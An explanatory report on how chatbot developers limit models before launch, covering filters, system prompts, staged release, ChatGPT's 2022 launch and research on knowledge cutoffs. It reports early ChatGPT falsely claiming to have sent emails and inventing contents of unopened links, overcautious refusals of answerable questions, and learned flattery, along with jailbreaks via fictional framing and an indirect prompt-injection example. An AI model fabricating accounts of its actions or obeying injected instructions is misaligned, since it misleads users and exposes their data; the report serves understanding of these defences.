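# Safeguards at a chatbot's public launch: knowledge cutoffs, disabled web browsing and refusal filters

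## What a developer can limit before a chatbot goes public

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. The core of a modern chatbot is a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text of its own. Nobody can predict everything such a model will write, so developers set limits before they release it. They decide what the model learns, whether it can read the web, which requests it declines and who may use it. In this report, a safeguard is any such limit that reduces harm, even if the developer adopted it for another reason, such as cost.

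The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT joins several models to a chat window, content checks and web access. Some safeguards are inside the model, and changing them requires more training. A developer can change the safeguards in the surrounding software without changing the model.

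### Before the first message

A developer first pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, much of it from the internet. Each time the model predicts the text wrongly, the training program slightly adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Bengio and colleagues say pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but little sense of how to behave in a conversation.

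The text collected for training stops at some date, so the model has no knowledge of later events. The developer can also leave out material such as virology papers that might help someone make a weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, such filtering seems to work better on whole fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and it is hard to do accurately on such large data sets.

Later training turns the base model into an assistant. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI (2022) described in the post that introduced ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which scores replies, and adjusted the chatbot to produce replies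 with high scores. It repeated this process several times.

In refusal training, developers use the same kind of training to make a model decline certain requests. The raters' weaknesses affect what the model learns. People like agreement, for example, so models can learn to flatter. OpenAI also reported in 2022 that training its model to be more careful made it decline questions that it could have answered correctly.

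### One message, from prompt to answer

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much over-the-counter fever medicine to give a three-year-old. The parent sees a text box and then a reply, but the message can pass through several separate pieces of software in between.

The first addition is the system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which the company publishes for one of its Claude models, contains rules on weapons and malicious code, a slot for the current date, and a notice that the model's reliable knowledge ends with May 2026. It also contains a rule that applies to this parent. If web search is on, the model should find the product's label, confirm it against an official copy and report the dose for the child's age and weight. If search is off, it should give no number from memory and refer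 the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

A system prompt can change a model's behaviour without retraining. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on political requests through its API (the interface through which other companies' software reaches the model) with no added instructions, and on its own website, where the system prompt includes a request to be even-handed. The model acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases through the API and in 60.2% on the website. But a system prompt can conflict with what the user types. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a ranking for such conflicts. Users and outside developers can change defaults, such as tone, but cannot override the hard rules. OpenAI acknowledges there that its models do not yet follow the ranking perfectly.

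The input filter, a separate program or model, checks the message next. OpenAI's moderation model, which is free for outside developers, covers thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. It gives each category a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning more confidence that the content belongs there. The parent's question should score low on all of them. When a message scores high, the developer can reject it, ask the user to rephrase or send it to a human reviewer. The developer can also use fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic chose this for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Requests that its filters linked to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to an older model, and the user received a notice. To save time, a developer can run the filter and the model at the same time and discard the reply if the filter flags the message.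 OpenAI's *How to use the moderation API* recommends this design but warns that the developer still pays for the discarded replies.

The message now reaches the model, which may answer, decline because of its refusal training, or call a tool. A tool is an outside program, such as a search engine. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation as text for the model to read. The developer can also withhold the tool, in which case the model refers the parent to the label instead of giving a dose.

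Checks can also cover what passes through a tool. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) proposes defences at three points in chatbots that look up documents before they answer. The first screens the user's message before the lookup, the second restricts which instructions the model may follow based on their source, and the third inspects the finished reply for signs that an attack has succeeded.

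That last inspection is one kind of output filter. Output filters can catch unwanted replies to requests that look innocent. In OpenAI's guide, a request for a detailed scene from a violent film passed the input check, but the output check blocked the reply. OpenAI's scores arrive only after the model finishes the reply, so an application that displays text as the model writes it has already shown the words. The filter can also flag an appropriate refusal because it mentions the harmful subject.

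A message can therefore end in four ways, which *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) counts separately: the input filter blocks it, the model refuses, the output filter blocks the reply, or the user gets an answer. When an input filter was in place, it caused most of the refusals of harmless prompts in that study, and the model caused few. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts all failures on harmless prompts together, on the ground that the user cannot tell them apart and has no reason to care. The distinction matters to the developer, however, because moving a filter's threshold is far easier than retraining a model. In the same study, the undefended model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts, but it refused 39 when given a short added instruction that primed it to refuse.

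### The harms at stake

Safeguards against wrong doses do little about other kinds of harm. Developers guard most heavily against dangerous instructions, meaning help with weapons, malicious software or attacks. Their main concern is uplift, which is help that a person could not have found elsewhere, for instance with a search engine. Dangerous requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans for biological emergencies, where the answer could help a health official or an attacker. A person can also spread a harmful task over several innocent-looking messages, and a filter that scores each message alone can miss it. For this reason, Anthropic's system prompt instructs the model to judge the conversation as a whole.

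Whether to block offensive text, such as harassment or unwanted sexual content, depends more on the setting. OpenAI suggests that a creative writing site might allow material that other services would block.

Even when nobody intends to mislead, a model can produce invented facts as fluently as true ones, or repeat facts that have changed since its training data ended. None of OpenAI's thirteen filter categories covers falsehood, so developers have to rely on training, the system prompt or a web search to limit it. Training alone gives mixed results. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on factual questions in 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. It gave more right answers than its predecessor but also slightly more wrong ones, which means it declined to answer less often.

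The remaining harms grow once a chatbot can read and act outside the conversation. Private data can leak from the training text, so developers try to remove personal details from it. Private data can also leak from any mailbox or file the chatbot can open. Attackers can manipulate the model through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in outside content that the chatbot will read. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's private messages to the attacker.

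The same trick can make a chatbot take unwanted actions, but it can also take them without an attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for a model with strong hacking abilities, treats misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers with separate defences. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model lists unauthorised transactions and data loss among the actions it tested for. One remedy is sandboxing, which restricts what the model can change in the outside world but makes the chatbot less useful for tasks that require such changes.

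### Two kinds of error

Every filter that sorts messages into harmful and harmless makes mistakes in both directions. A false positive is a harmless message that the filter treats as harmful. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a developer describes a customer-support chatbot for a Brazilian company. The filter flagged a customer's message for violence, with a score of about 36%, when the customer wrote in Portuguese that the time clock had failed to register some employees who clocked in that day. The developer guessed that this happened because the Portuguese verb for clocking in also means to beat someone.

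The developer responded by blocking only messages that scored above 50%. This lets the time-clock complaint through, but it can also produce false negatives, which are harmful messages that the check lets pass. For example, an angry customer might write to the same chatbot that he knows which bus the clerk takes home. If the filter gives this veiled threat a score of 40%, the new rule lets it through, although the old rule would have blocked it.

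A filter that blocks fewer harmless messages usually misses more harmful ones, and vice versa, because the two kinds overlap in the middle of its scoring range. Raising the threshold for blocking lets more of both through, and lowering it does the opposite. Where to set it depends on which mistake does more harm. For Fable 5, Anthropic judged misuse to be the worse outcome and set its filters cautiously, knowing that they would catch harmless requests. It reported that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified triggers, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm.

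The trade-off holds for a given filter or model, but a better one can refuse more forbidden requests and also help with more permitted ones. In Anthropic's tests on coding requests, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of those that broke the company's rules, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted ones, up from 88.7%. Such counts contain errors. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* used a keyword search to spot refusals, and one of the three it recorded for the unfiltered model on harmless prompts was actually an answer.

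### Forms of release

Finally, a developer can limit who gets the chatbot and when. Most releases begin with an internal test, in which only the developer's staff use the model. Even this step carries risk with capable models, because a model that can break into computer systems could do so from the developer's own network. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model stays within its instructions, before employees could use it.

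A research preview opens an unfinished product to outsiders so that the developer can learn from how they use it. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview and asked users to report harmful replies and filter mistakes. The label lowers expectations but does not in itself limit how many people the product reaches.

Staged release limits the number of people who can use a model, at least for a while, by giving it to small or vetted groups before the general public. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that early users find faults while few people are exposed to them, and that the developer can repair or withdraw the model as long as it runs on the developer's own servers. A developer can also release smaller versions of a model first. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2019 OpenAI released its language model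 GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size over nine months. The same paper describes how staged release failed for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI first offered as a hosted service. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Nobody can recall weights once copies are circulating, so staged release protects the public only while the developer controls them.

A product is generally available when anyone who accepts the terms and pays any fee can use it. One model can be in general and restricted release at once. In June 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available and on the same day gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the filters lifted. Anthropic also planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for about two weeks, then charge extra for it, then include it again.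 It cited a shortage of computing capacity.

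## ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the reasons for its limits

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public as a free research preview. Its model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. The model's knowledge stopped at about September 2021, fourteen months before the launch, and it could not open a web page or run a search. OpenAI had trained it to decline some requests. A separate filter, OpenAI's Moderation API, warned about or blocked some kinds of unsafe content.

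OpenAI presented the training and the filter as safety measures. People often describe the knowledge cutoff and the missing web access that way too, but these seem to have other explanations. The difference matters because a company that leaves a feature out for convenience may add it as soon as adding it becomes more convenient. ChatGPT began to get web access less than four months after the launch.

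### A preview with low expectations

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the project and described its origins in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Schulman had worked on WebGPT, an experimental model that answered questions using a web browser, and had noticed that people usually want to ask follow-up questions. His team therefore spent most of 2022 working on a conversational assistant. Colleagues lost interest in it for a while after GPT-4, a stronger model, finished training in August.

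That autumn OpenAI shelved the chatbot to work on tools for particular fields, according to a Forbes report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The company returned to the chatbot in November, after those tools failed to catch on internally. The Verge (2024) reports that Schulman made the final decision to launch two weeks before the end of the month. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to finish in time, although much of the system already existed.

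OpenAI's staff have given several reasons for going ahead. In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, described the preview as mainly an attempt to fix flaws using public feedback. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026) that he wanted the systems that serve a language model to the public tested in real use before GPT-4 came out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also hoped to beat a competitor to market, according to an article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* (2025). Some employees worried that the company was rushing out an unfinished product. The three motives are compatible, and only the first has much to do with safety.

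Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected a large audience. Brockman recalls that the company had to pay its roughly 200 early testers. In an account that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. According to the same account, many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. This suggests that a fairly small group decided what ChatGPT could and could not do, which makes the recollections of that group's leader unusually valuable. It does not mean that OpenAI skipped safety work, and the company's launch post thanks Agarwal, among others.

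### Which limits OpenAI meant as safeguards

The filter was the most clearly deliberate of the limits. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it was using the Moderation API against unsafe content. According to a Time investigation summarised in Wikipedia's *ChatGPT* as it stood in February 2023, OpenAI's contractor Sama paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence, sexual abuse and other toxic material. The workers described the experience as "torture". OpenAI used the labels to train a model that detects such text.

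RLHF, the training on human rankings of replies, taught ChatGPT to refuse requests and also made it pleasant enough to attract a million people. In the launch post, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" and gave an example. Asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, the earlier model InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506 and then played along with the question. OpenAI chose the example itself and published no rates with it, so the size of the reductions is unknown. Schulman told Patel that this later stage of training aims at answers that people will like and find useful.

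ChatGPT's knowledge stopped in September 2021 because its initial training data ended then, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is allowed to browse the internet once again* (2023). GPT-4 had the same cutoff when it was released in March 2023, so OpenAI had not chosen an old cutoff just for the preview.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-4 from the public for about six months after training it could also count as a safeguard. Schulman recalled that early versions were sometimes amazing but also invented facts and produced "pretty unhinged outputs", which the delay kept from the public. But his team had begun building the chat assistant on GPT-3.5 before GPT-4 was finished, so safety concerns aren't needed to explain ChatGPT's use of the weaker model either.

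The dispute over whether the limits were intentional is mostly about web access. OpenAI's launch post did not mention browsing, either as a missing feature or as a danger. Schulman told Patel that the team had been developing browsing for the chatbot and later gave it less emphasis "because the model's internal knowledge was so good". He also said browsing was not the most interesting thing about the product.

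Schulman was in a position to know, and his explanation is simple, but it is one person's memory from about a year and a half later. It is also incomplete, because a team can give a feature less emphasis and still ship it. The two-week rush before the launch could explain why the feature was left out, and so could a safety concern that Schulman did not mention.

In the first days, users who got ChatGPT to repeat its system prompt reported that it contained the line "Browsing: disabled", which fits his account. The report is weak evidence alone because a model can invent such text, but the line is what one would expect if the team had built browsing and then left it out. It does not explain the decision. ChatGPT was offline because the surrounding software gave the model no tool for reaching the web, not because of the line in the prompt. As users pointed out at the time, telling ChatGPT that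 browsing was on did not connect it to anything. Its responses then contained invented search results instead of apologies for having no connection.

OpenAI knew that web access carried risks. Its 2021 work on WebGPT had shown that the model sometimes quoted unreliable sources. When the company announced a browsing plugin in March 2023, it acknowledged that a connected ChatGPT might send fraudulent emails or get round safety restrictions, TechCrunch reported that day. It first offered the plugin to a small group from a waiting list. This makes a safety motive in 2022 plausible, but the 2023 warnings were about a new feature, and TechCrunch's report does not connect them with the decision to launch ChatGPT without browsing. On the evidence so far, the claim that OpenAI disabled browsing to keep people safe is a guess, and the one insider who has explained the decision gave a different reason.

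Whatever the reason for it, ChatGPT's lack of web access and tools acted as a safeguard from the first day. The chatbot could not fetch a web page and obey instructions that an attacker had hidden there, and it could not send anyone an email.

### The costs at launch

OpenAI listed ChatGPT's faults in the launch post, beginning with its habit of writing "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". This was hard to fix, in part because a more careful model also declined questions that it could answer. OpenAI could not simply train the model to be careful in the right places, partly because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check replies against. Training the model to imitate people's answers was also a problem, because those answers reflect what the person knows. When a trainer confidently states a fact that the model lacks, the model learns to sound confident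 anyway.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT might respond that it did not know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. Users therefore could not tell from a refusal whether the model lacked the knowledge, had been trained to be cautious about the subject, or was reacting to a phrase. The post gives no figure for how often ChatGPT declined questions it could have answered.

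OpenAI also warned that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, and that "for now" the filter would miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. To encourage reports, it ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its paid services. The company was especially interested in harmful replies that users received without trying to provoke them.

The lack of web access caused a problem that the post did not mention. Early versions of the model played the role of an assistant so fully that they reported sending an email or ordering a car when they could do neither. Schulman's team corrected this with surprisingly little data. He recalled using about 30 examples in which the model explained that it lacked an ability, and the training generalized to many abilities that the examples did not cover.

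ChatGPT could not access the internet, but it did not always say so when given a web address. *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet* (2023) describes a test from March 2023 in which Willison gave the chatbot four addresses of news articles he had made up. Two had headlines about Taylor Swift and pandas, and ChatGPT dismissed them as fiction. The third had a believable headline about science education and a March 2023 date, which ChatGPT took to be in the future. When Willison changed the year to 2021, ChatGPT produced a detailed summary of the made-up article.

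The chatbot's replies in this test never included a warning that it could not open links. In another test, it responded with a request for a publicly accessible link to a document, although no link would have worked. Willison had used ChatGPT since its launch and wrote that he had still nearly been fooled. Keeping the chatbot offline protected users from bad web pages, but it could still present them with imaginary ones. A handful of trials by one person cannot show how common this problem was, but they show how it worked. The model used the words in an address to estimate whether such a page was likely to exist and, if it was, made up the page's contents.

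### How early users and journalists judged the safeguards

Users began testing ChatGPT's refusals immediately and broke its safety features in less than a day, according to a post from the first week preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022). Some of their methods had stopped working by the time the post appeared, so OpenAI was probably blocking them as it learned of them.

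Many of the successful attempts to get around the safeguards changed the setting of a request but not its substance. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* (2022), in the newsletter of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, called the safeguards "brittle". ChatGPT refused to explain how to break into a house when asked directly, but gave instructions when a character in a story asked the same question. The article also reports that ChatGPT, when asked for a program to rate scientists by race and sex, wrote one that favoured white men. Other users obtained instructions for making a petrol bomb, and the security company Check Point found that the chatbot could write malicious software and phishing emails.

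The refusals held in some cases. Wikipedia's article cites a Toronto Star reporter who tricked ChatGPT into endorsing Russia's invasion of Ukraine but could not get it to argue, even as fiction, that the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, was guilty of treason. Alex Kantrowitz of Slate praised its replies about Nazi Germany. When a user brought up the highways Hitler built, its reply mentioned the regime's use of forced labour.

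Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, focused on the overall pattern of failures. He saw ChatGPT as a global version of an experiment he had recently described, in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train a story-writing model never to produce violent scenes. The training made the model reluctant to write such scenes, but skilled users could always find a way round it. The legal publication Lawfare reached a similar conclusion after getting ChatGPT to produce bigoted text without much difficulty. It judged that the standards had become stricter since earlier versions, but that ChatGPT still could not enforce them against a clever user.

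These reports show that determined people could get past the safeguards. They cannot be used to estimate how often the safeguards worked, because users shared their successes and had little reason to post refusals. The Toronto Star's account is useful partly because it includes a failed attempt. The testers also provoked the chatbot on purpose, whereas OpenAI had asked mainly for reports of harm that arose without provocation.

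The best early example of ChatGPT causing harm without being tricked came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. In December 2022 the site temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because its moderators could no longer cope with the volume of misleading ones. Users had asked the chatbot ordinary programming questions and posted its fluent but often wrong replies. Neither the refusals nor the filter could stop a reply for being wrong.

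### Two releases by Meta

Meta had released two language models to the public earlier in 2022, and both did badly. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released in August, could search the web. TechCrunch recalled that it "quickly went off the rails", producing conspiracy theories and offensive remarks in response to certain prompts. On its own, this case might suggest that ChatGPT fared better because it was offline.

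Galactica counts against that reading, because it embarrassed Meta without searching the web. Meta presented the model in November 2022 as an aid for researchers writing scientific papers. It wrote from what it had learned in training, and users of the public demo soon got it to write serious-sounding essays on land squid and on the health benefits of eating ground glass. Meta withdrew the demo within days, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

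The comparison supports few further conclusions because the three models differed in their training, their purpose and their makers' promises, as well as in web access. ChatGPT had been through several rounds of human feedback on conversations and ran alongside a filter. TechCrunch's brief account of BlenderBot 3 also does not identify the source of the offensive remarks, which could have been web pages, the model's training text or the users who were baiting it.

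A model's withdrawal is not a reliable measure of how bad its answers were. Meta withdrew Galactica, but OpenAI kept ChatGPT online even though it also mixed facts with nonsense, badly enough for Stack Overflow to ban its answers. One likely reason is that the companies had promised different things. Meta had offered Galactica to scientists, for whom a convincing false paper is especially harmful, while OpenAI had called ChatGPT a preview and published a list of its faults. Meta may also have had more to lose. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that the company was hesitant to release a rival to ChatGPT because of the risk to its reputation.

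A somewhat closer comparison is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It ran on a newer OpenAI model and could search the web. It made errors in its first demonstration, and in a two-hour conversation it told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him. Microsoft blamed the strange behaviour on long sessions, saying that 15 or more questions could confuse the model. The company kept web search but limited each conversation to five turns.

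## How a knowledge cutoff arises and how well the model knows its own

ChatGPT launched about 14 months after its September 2021 knowledge cutoff. Building a model takes a long time, so a gap like this can arise without anyone deciding to exclude recent events.

### From frozen data to an old model

A developer first collects text, mostly from copies of the web made by automated programs. It then cleans the text, partly by removing junk and repeated passages, and at some point stops adding to it so that training can begin. After pretraining, the developer trains the model on human feedback, tests its safety and prepares it for release, but these steps teach the model little about recent events.

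OpenAI says the model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, so most of the 14-month delay came after training. Part of the delay was a business decision, because OpenAI had shelved the chatbot for some of the autumn.

The gap between a model's cutoff and the current date grows for as long as the model stays in service. By late September 2023 it was 24 months for the free version of ChatGPT, whose model still had the September 2021 cutoff. That week OpenAI announced that paying users could let ChatGPT browse the web and that the chatbot was "no longer limited to data before September 2021", according to Reuters' *ChatGPT users can now browse internet, OpenAI says* (2023). Browsing let the model read newer pages while answering but did not change its training data. In *New knowledge cutoff date* (2023), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user cited the announcement as a sign of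 newer training data, and another explained that it referred to browsing.

A developer could keep training a finished model on new text, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that this can be impractical for large models and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model learned before. New knowledge is therefore usually added all at once, when a new model replaces the old one.

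### Testing models on old versions of Wikipedia

The reported cutoff is the date a developer publishes for a model. The model's knowledge of some subjects may stop earlier, although a user might reasonably assume otherwise. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) give the hypothetical example of someone who asks for tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff of 2023 that learned the 2022 tax code. They call 2022 the model's effective cutoff for the tax code. One model can have different effective cutoffs for different sources.

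To find them, Cheng and colleagues gave models many versions of the same documents and checked which version each model predicted best. Their main test set contains about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, with one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. The measure is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. Let p₁ be the probability that the model gives to the first token of the text (a word or piece of a word), p₂ the probability it gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on up to N tokens. Then:

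perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. A model that learned mostly from 2019 copies of the page on Liverpool should have a lower perplexity on the 2019 wording than on the 2023 wording. Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexities for each month, leaving out the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. Sometimes the averages are similarly low for several months in a row, and then the date is only approximate.

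The method gave the expected dates for Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, models trained only on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and all three fitted the March 2020 versions best. In a second test on New York Times articles, their perplexity rose in early 2020, when the web pages in the Pile end.

For several newer models, the reported and effective cutoff dates were years apart. The training data for the RedPajama model included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best fitted the versions from mid-2019. The developers of FalconRW left out Wikipedia's own site, but their model still fitted versions from around January 2020 because other websites had copied the pages.

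Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause because these developers had published training data. Much of it came from Common Crawl, which regularly publishes new copies of a large part of the web. Each new copy contains a lot of old text, including outdated versions of Wikipedia pages hosted on other sites. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. The developers tried to remove duplicates, but their software missed pages that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Old versions could therefore appear several times, while pages in the 2023 copy typically appeared once.

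A comparison of two Pythia models supports this explanation. The Pile deliberately includes its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. The Pythia model trained without the repeats had no sharp match with March 2020 and fitted older text better. How often a version of a text appears in the training data seems to matter more than the date of the newest version.

The method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which limits it to open models, as Pęzik and colleagues point out. It also measures only how familiar the wording is. A model could assign the highest probability to the 2019 version of a city's page and still have learned from a news story who became mayor in 2022.

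### Testing models on dated news

Pęzik and colleagues tested knowledge more directly, with questions about the news. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They then selected 1,713 by hand, aiming for questions that nobody could have answered before the event. One question was about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death.

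The tested model must answer briefly or reply that it does not know. A second model compares each reply with the correct answer and grades the reply from 0 to 2. There are about seven questions for every week, which allows a statistical method to find the dates when the average grade changes abruptly. Many of the tested models had more than one such date. The table gives the results for six models.

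| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
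| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average grade was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It declined to answer nearly half the questions about the middle period. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have first trained the model on data ending in early 2023 and later added a limited amount of newer text. But in their results, twelve other models from eight other companies also drop in February 2023. It seems unlikely that so many companies ended a stage of training in the same month. A change in the questions, or in the amount of news text available for training, might explain the shared date better.

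GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's downloadable model, had a measured cutoff ten months before the declared one. It declined only 32% of questions about events after the measured date, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of those after its last drop. A misleading cutoff date does more harm when a model keeps answering, because it will make up many of its answers.

The models' own answers were often the least accurate. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021, almost three years before the cutoff OpenAI gives. September 2021 was the first ChatGPT's cutoff, and the newer model may have learned the date from the many ChatGPT replies since copied across the web.

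The version of GPT-3.5 in the table is more than a year newer than the one OpenAI launched in 2022, but it has the same reported cutoff. Its grades fell in September 2021, as expected, and fell again in April 2022, so it had some knowledge of the months in between. Users in the forum thread from September 2023 had noticed something similar in GPT-4, which gave them cutoffs of September 2021, October 2021 and January 2022. In one conversation it correctly described the death of the comedian Bob Saget on 9 January 2022, but in others it declined to discuss that month.

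A developer can partly convey how imprecise a model's knowledge cutoff is by publishing two dates. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a list on a personal website, Anthropic gives one date for the end of the training data and another for the period in which the model's knowledge is most extensive.

### What models claim to know

The exact date would matter less if a model could identify which facts it had learned. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether models can do this, using 2,226 facts about the American economy between 1999 and 2026. The facts were large companies' share prices, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and monthly figures such as inflation.

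In one round, the model picked the correct value from three or four options. In another, each option appeared twice, once as a claim to know the value and once as a guess. Many economic figures barely change from month to month, so a model could score well by repeating the previous value. Qian and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on 1,340 facts, selected and weighted so that this would not work. Random guessing would score about 27%.

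GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of those facts but labelled only 38% of the full set as known. It was still right on 61% of the facts it labelled unknown. For example, it labelled Intel's closing share price for January 2021 unknown, then correctly guessed $55.51.

The multiple-choice format may explain part of the gap, because recognising a price among four options is easier than producing it. A person with a vague memory might also call a correct choice a guess. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know, so those claims were somewhat informative, but its denials were much less so.

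Llama 3.3 70B erred in the other direction. Its accuracy on economic figures fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, but its self-reported knowledge extended seven quarters further, to early 2023. In Pęzik and colleagues' news test, its last drop came in September 2023. Its effective cutoff is therefore more than two years later for general news than for economic figures, and both precede the reported cutoff of December 2023.

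Qian and colleagues also instructed the models to answer as if the date were before the event. The share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. The instruction mainly changes how the model labels its answers, so a developer cannot create an earlier cutoff by writing one into the system prompt.

### Which year the model takes it to be

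A language model also has no clock, so unless the system prompt, the user or a tool supplies the date, it can only produce one that fits its training. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this using grammar and direct questions.

The grammar test uses the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compares the probabilities a model gives to past-tense verbs with those it gives to present and future ones. As the year in the sentence increases, "was" becomes less likely and "will" more likely. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the past tense is less likely. In 13 models that had only been pretrained, it differed from the end of the training data by ten months on average. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method was off by 2.7 years on the same models, but the comparison is a little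 unfair because they were looking for the version a model had learned best, not the end of its data.

Training in stages can change the implied year. The developers of OLMo 2 first trained it on general web text and then on a smaller, carefully chosen collection. For the smaller of two OLMo 2 models, the implied year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second.

Direct questions produced less stable answers at first. After pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After its developers trained it on example instructions and replies, its answer was always 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in those examples, for instance by 200, the answer shifted by the same amount.

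The year implied by a model's verb tenses was much harder to change than the year it stated. In tests of 351 different years, a version of the small OLMo 2 model that had learned to use a date in its system prompt stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. The best of the other models tested reached 53% on verb tense. The models were only completing a few words, so these figures don't measure how often a chatbot will make mistakes about time in ordinary conversation. They do suggest that adding today's date to the system prompt can correct what a chatbot states about the date without adjusting everything else it learned.

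### How a wrong date leads to denial

Suppose a user mentions a war that broke out a year after the model's cutoff, so the training text does not mention it. If the user had dated the war to well before the cutoff, this absence would be good evidence that the user was mistaken, because the text would almost certainly have mentioned such a war. It is no evidence against a later war. A model that treats the end of its data as the present can miss this difference and tell the user that the war never happened.

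In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 made this kind of mistake about the date itself when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release. It had no training data from 2025, and its search tool was off. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, its replies kept disputing Karpathy's statement that the year was 2025. Once it saw the date for itself, its reply described "a massive case of temporal shock".

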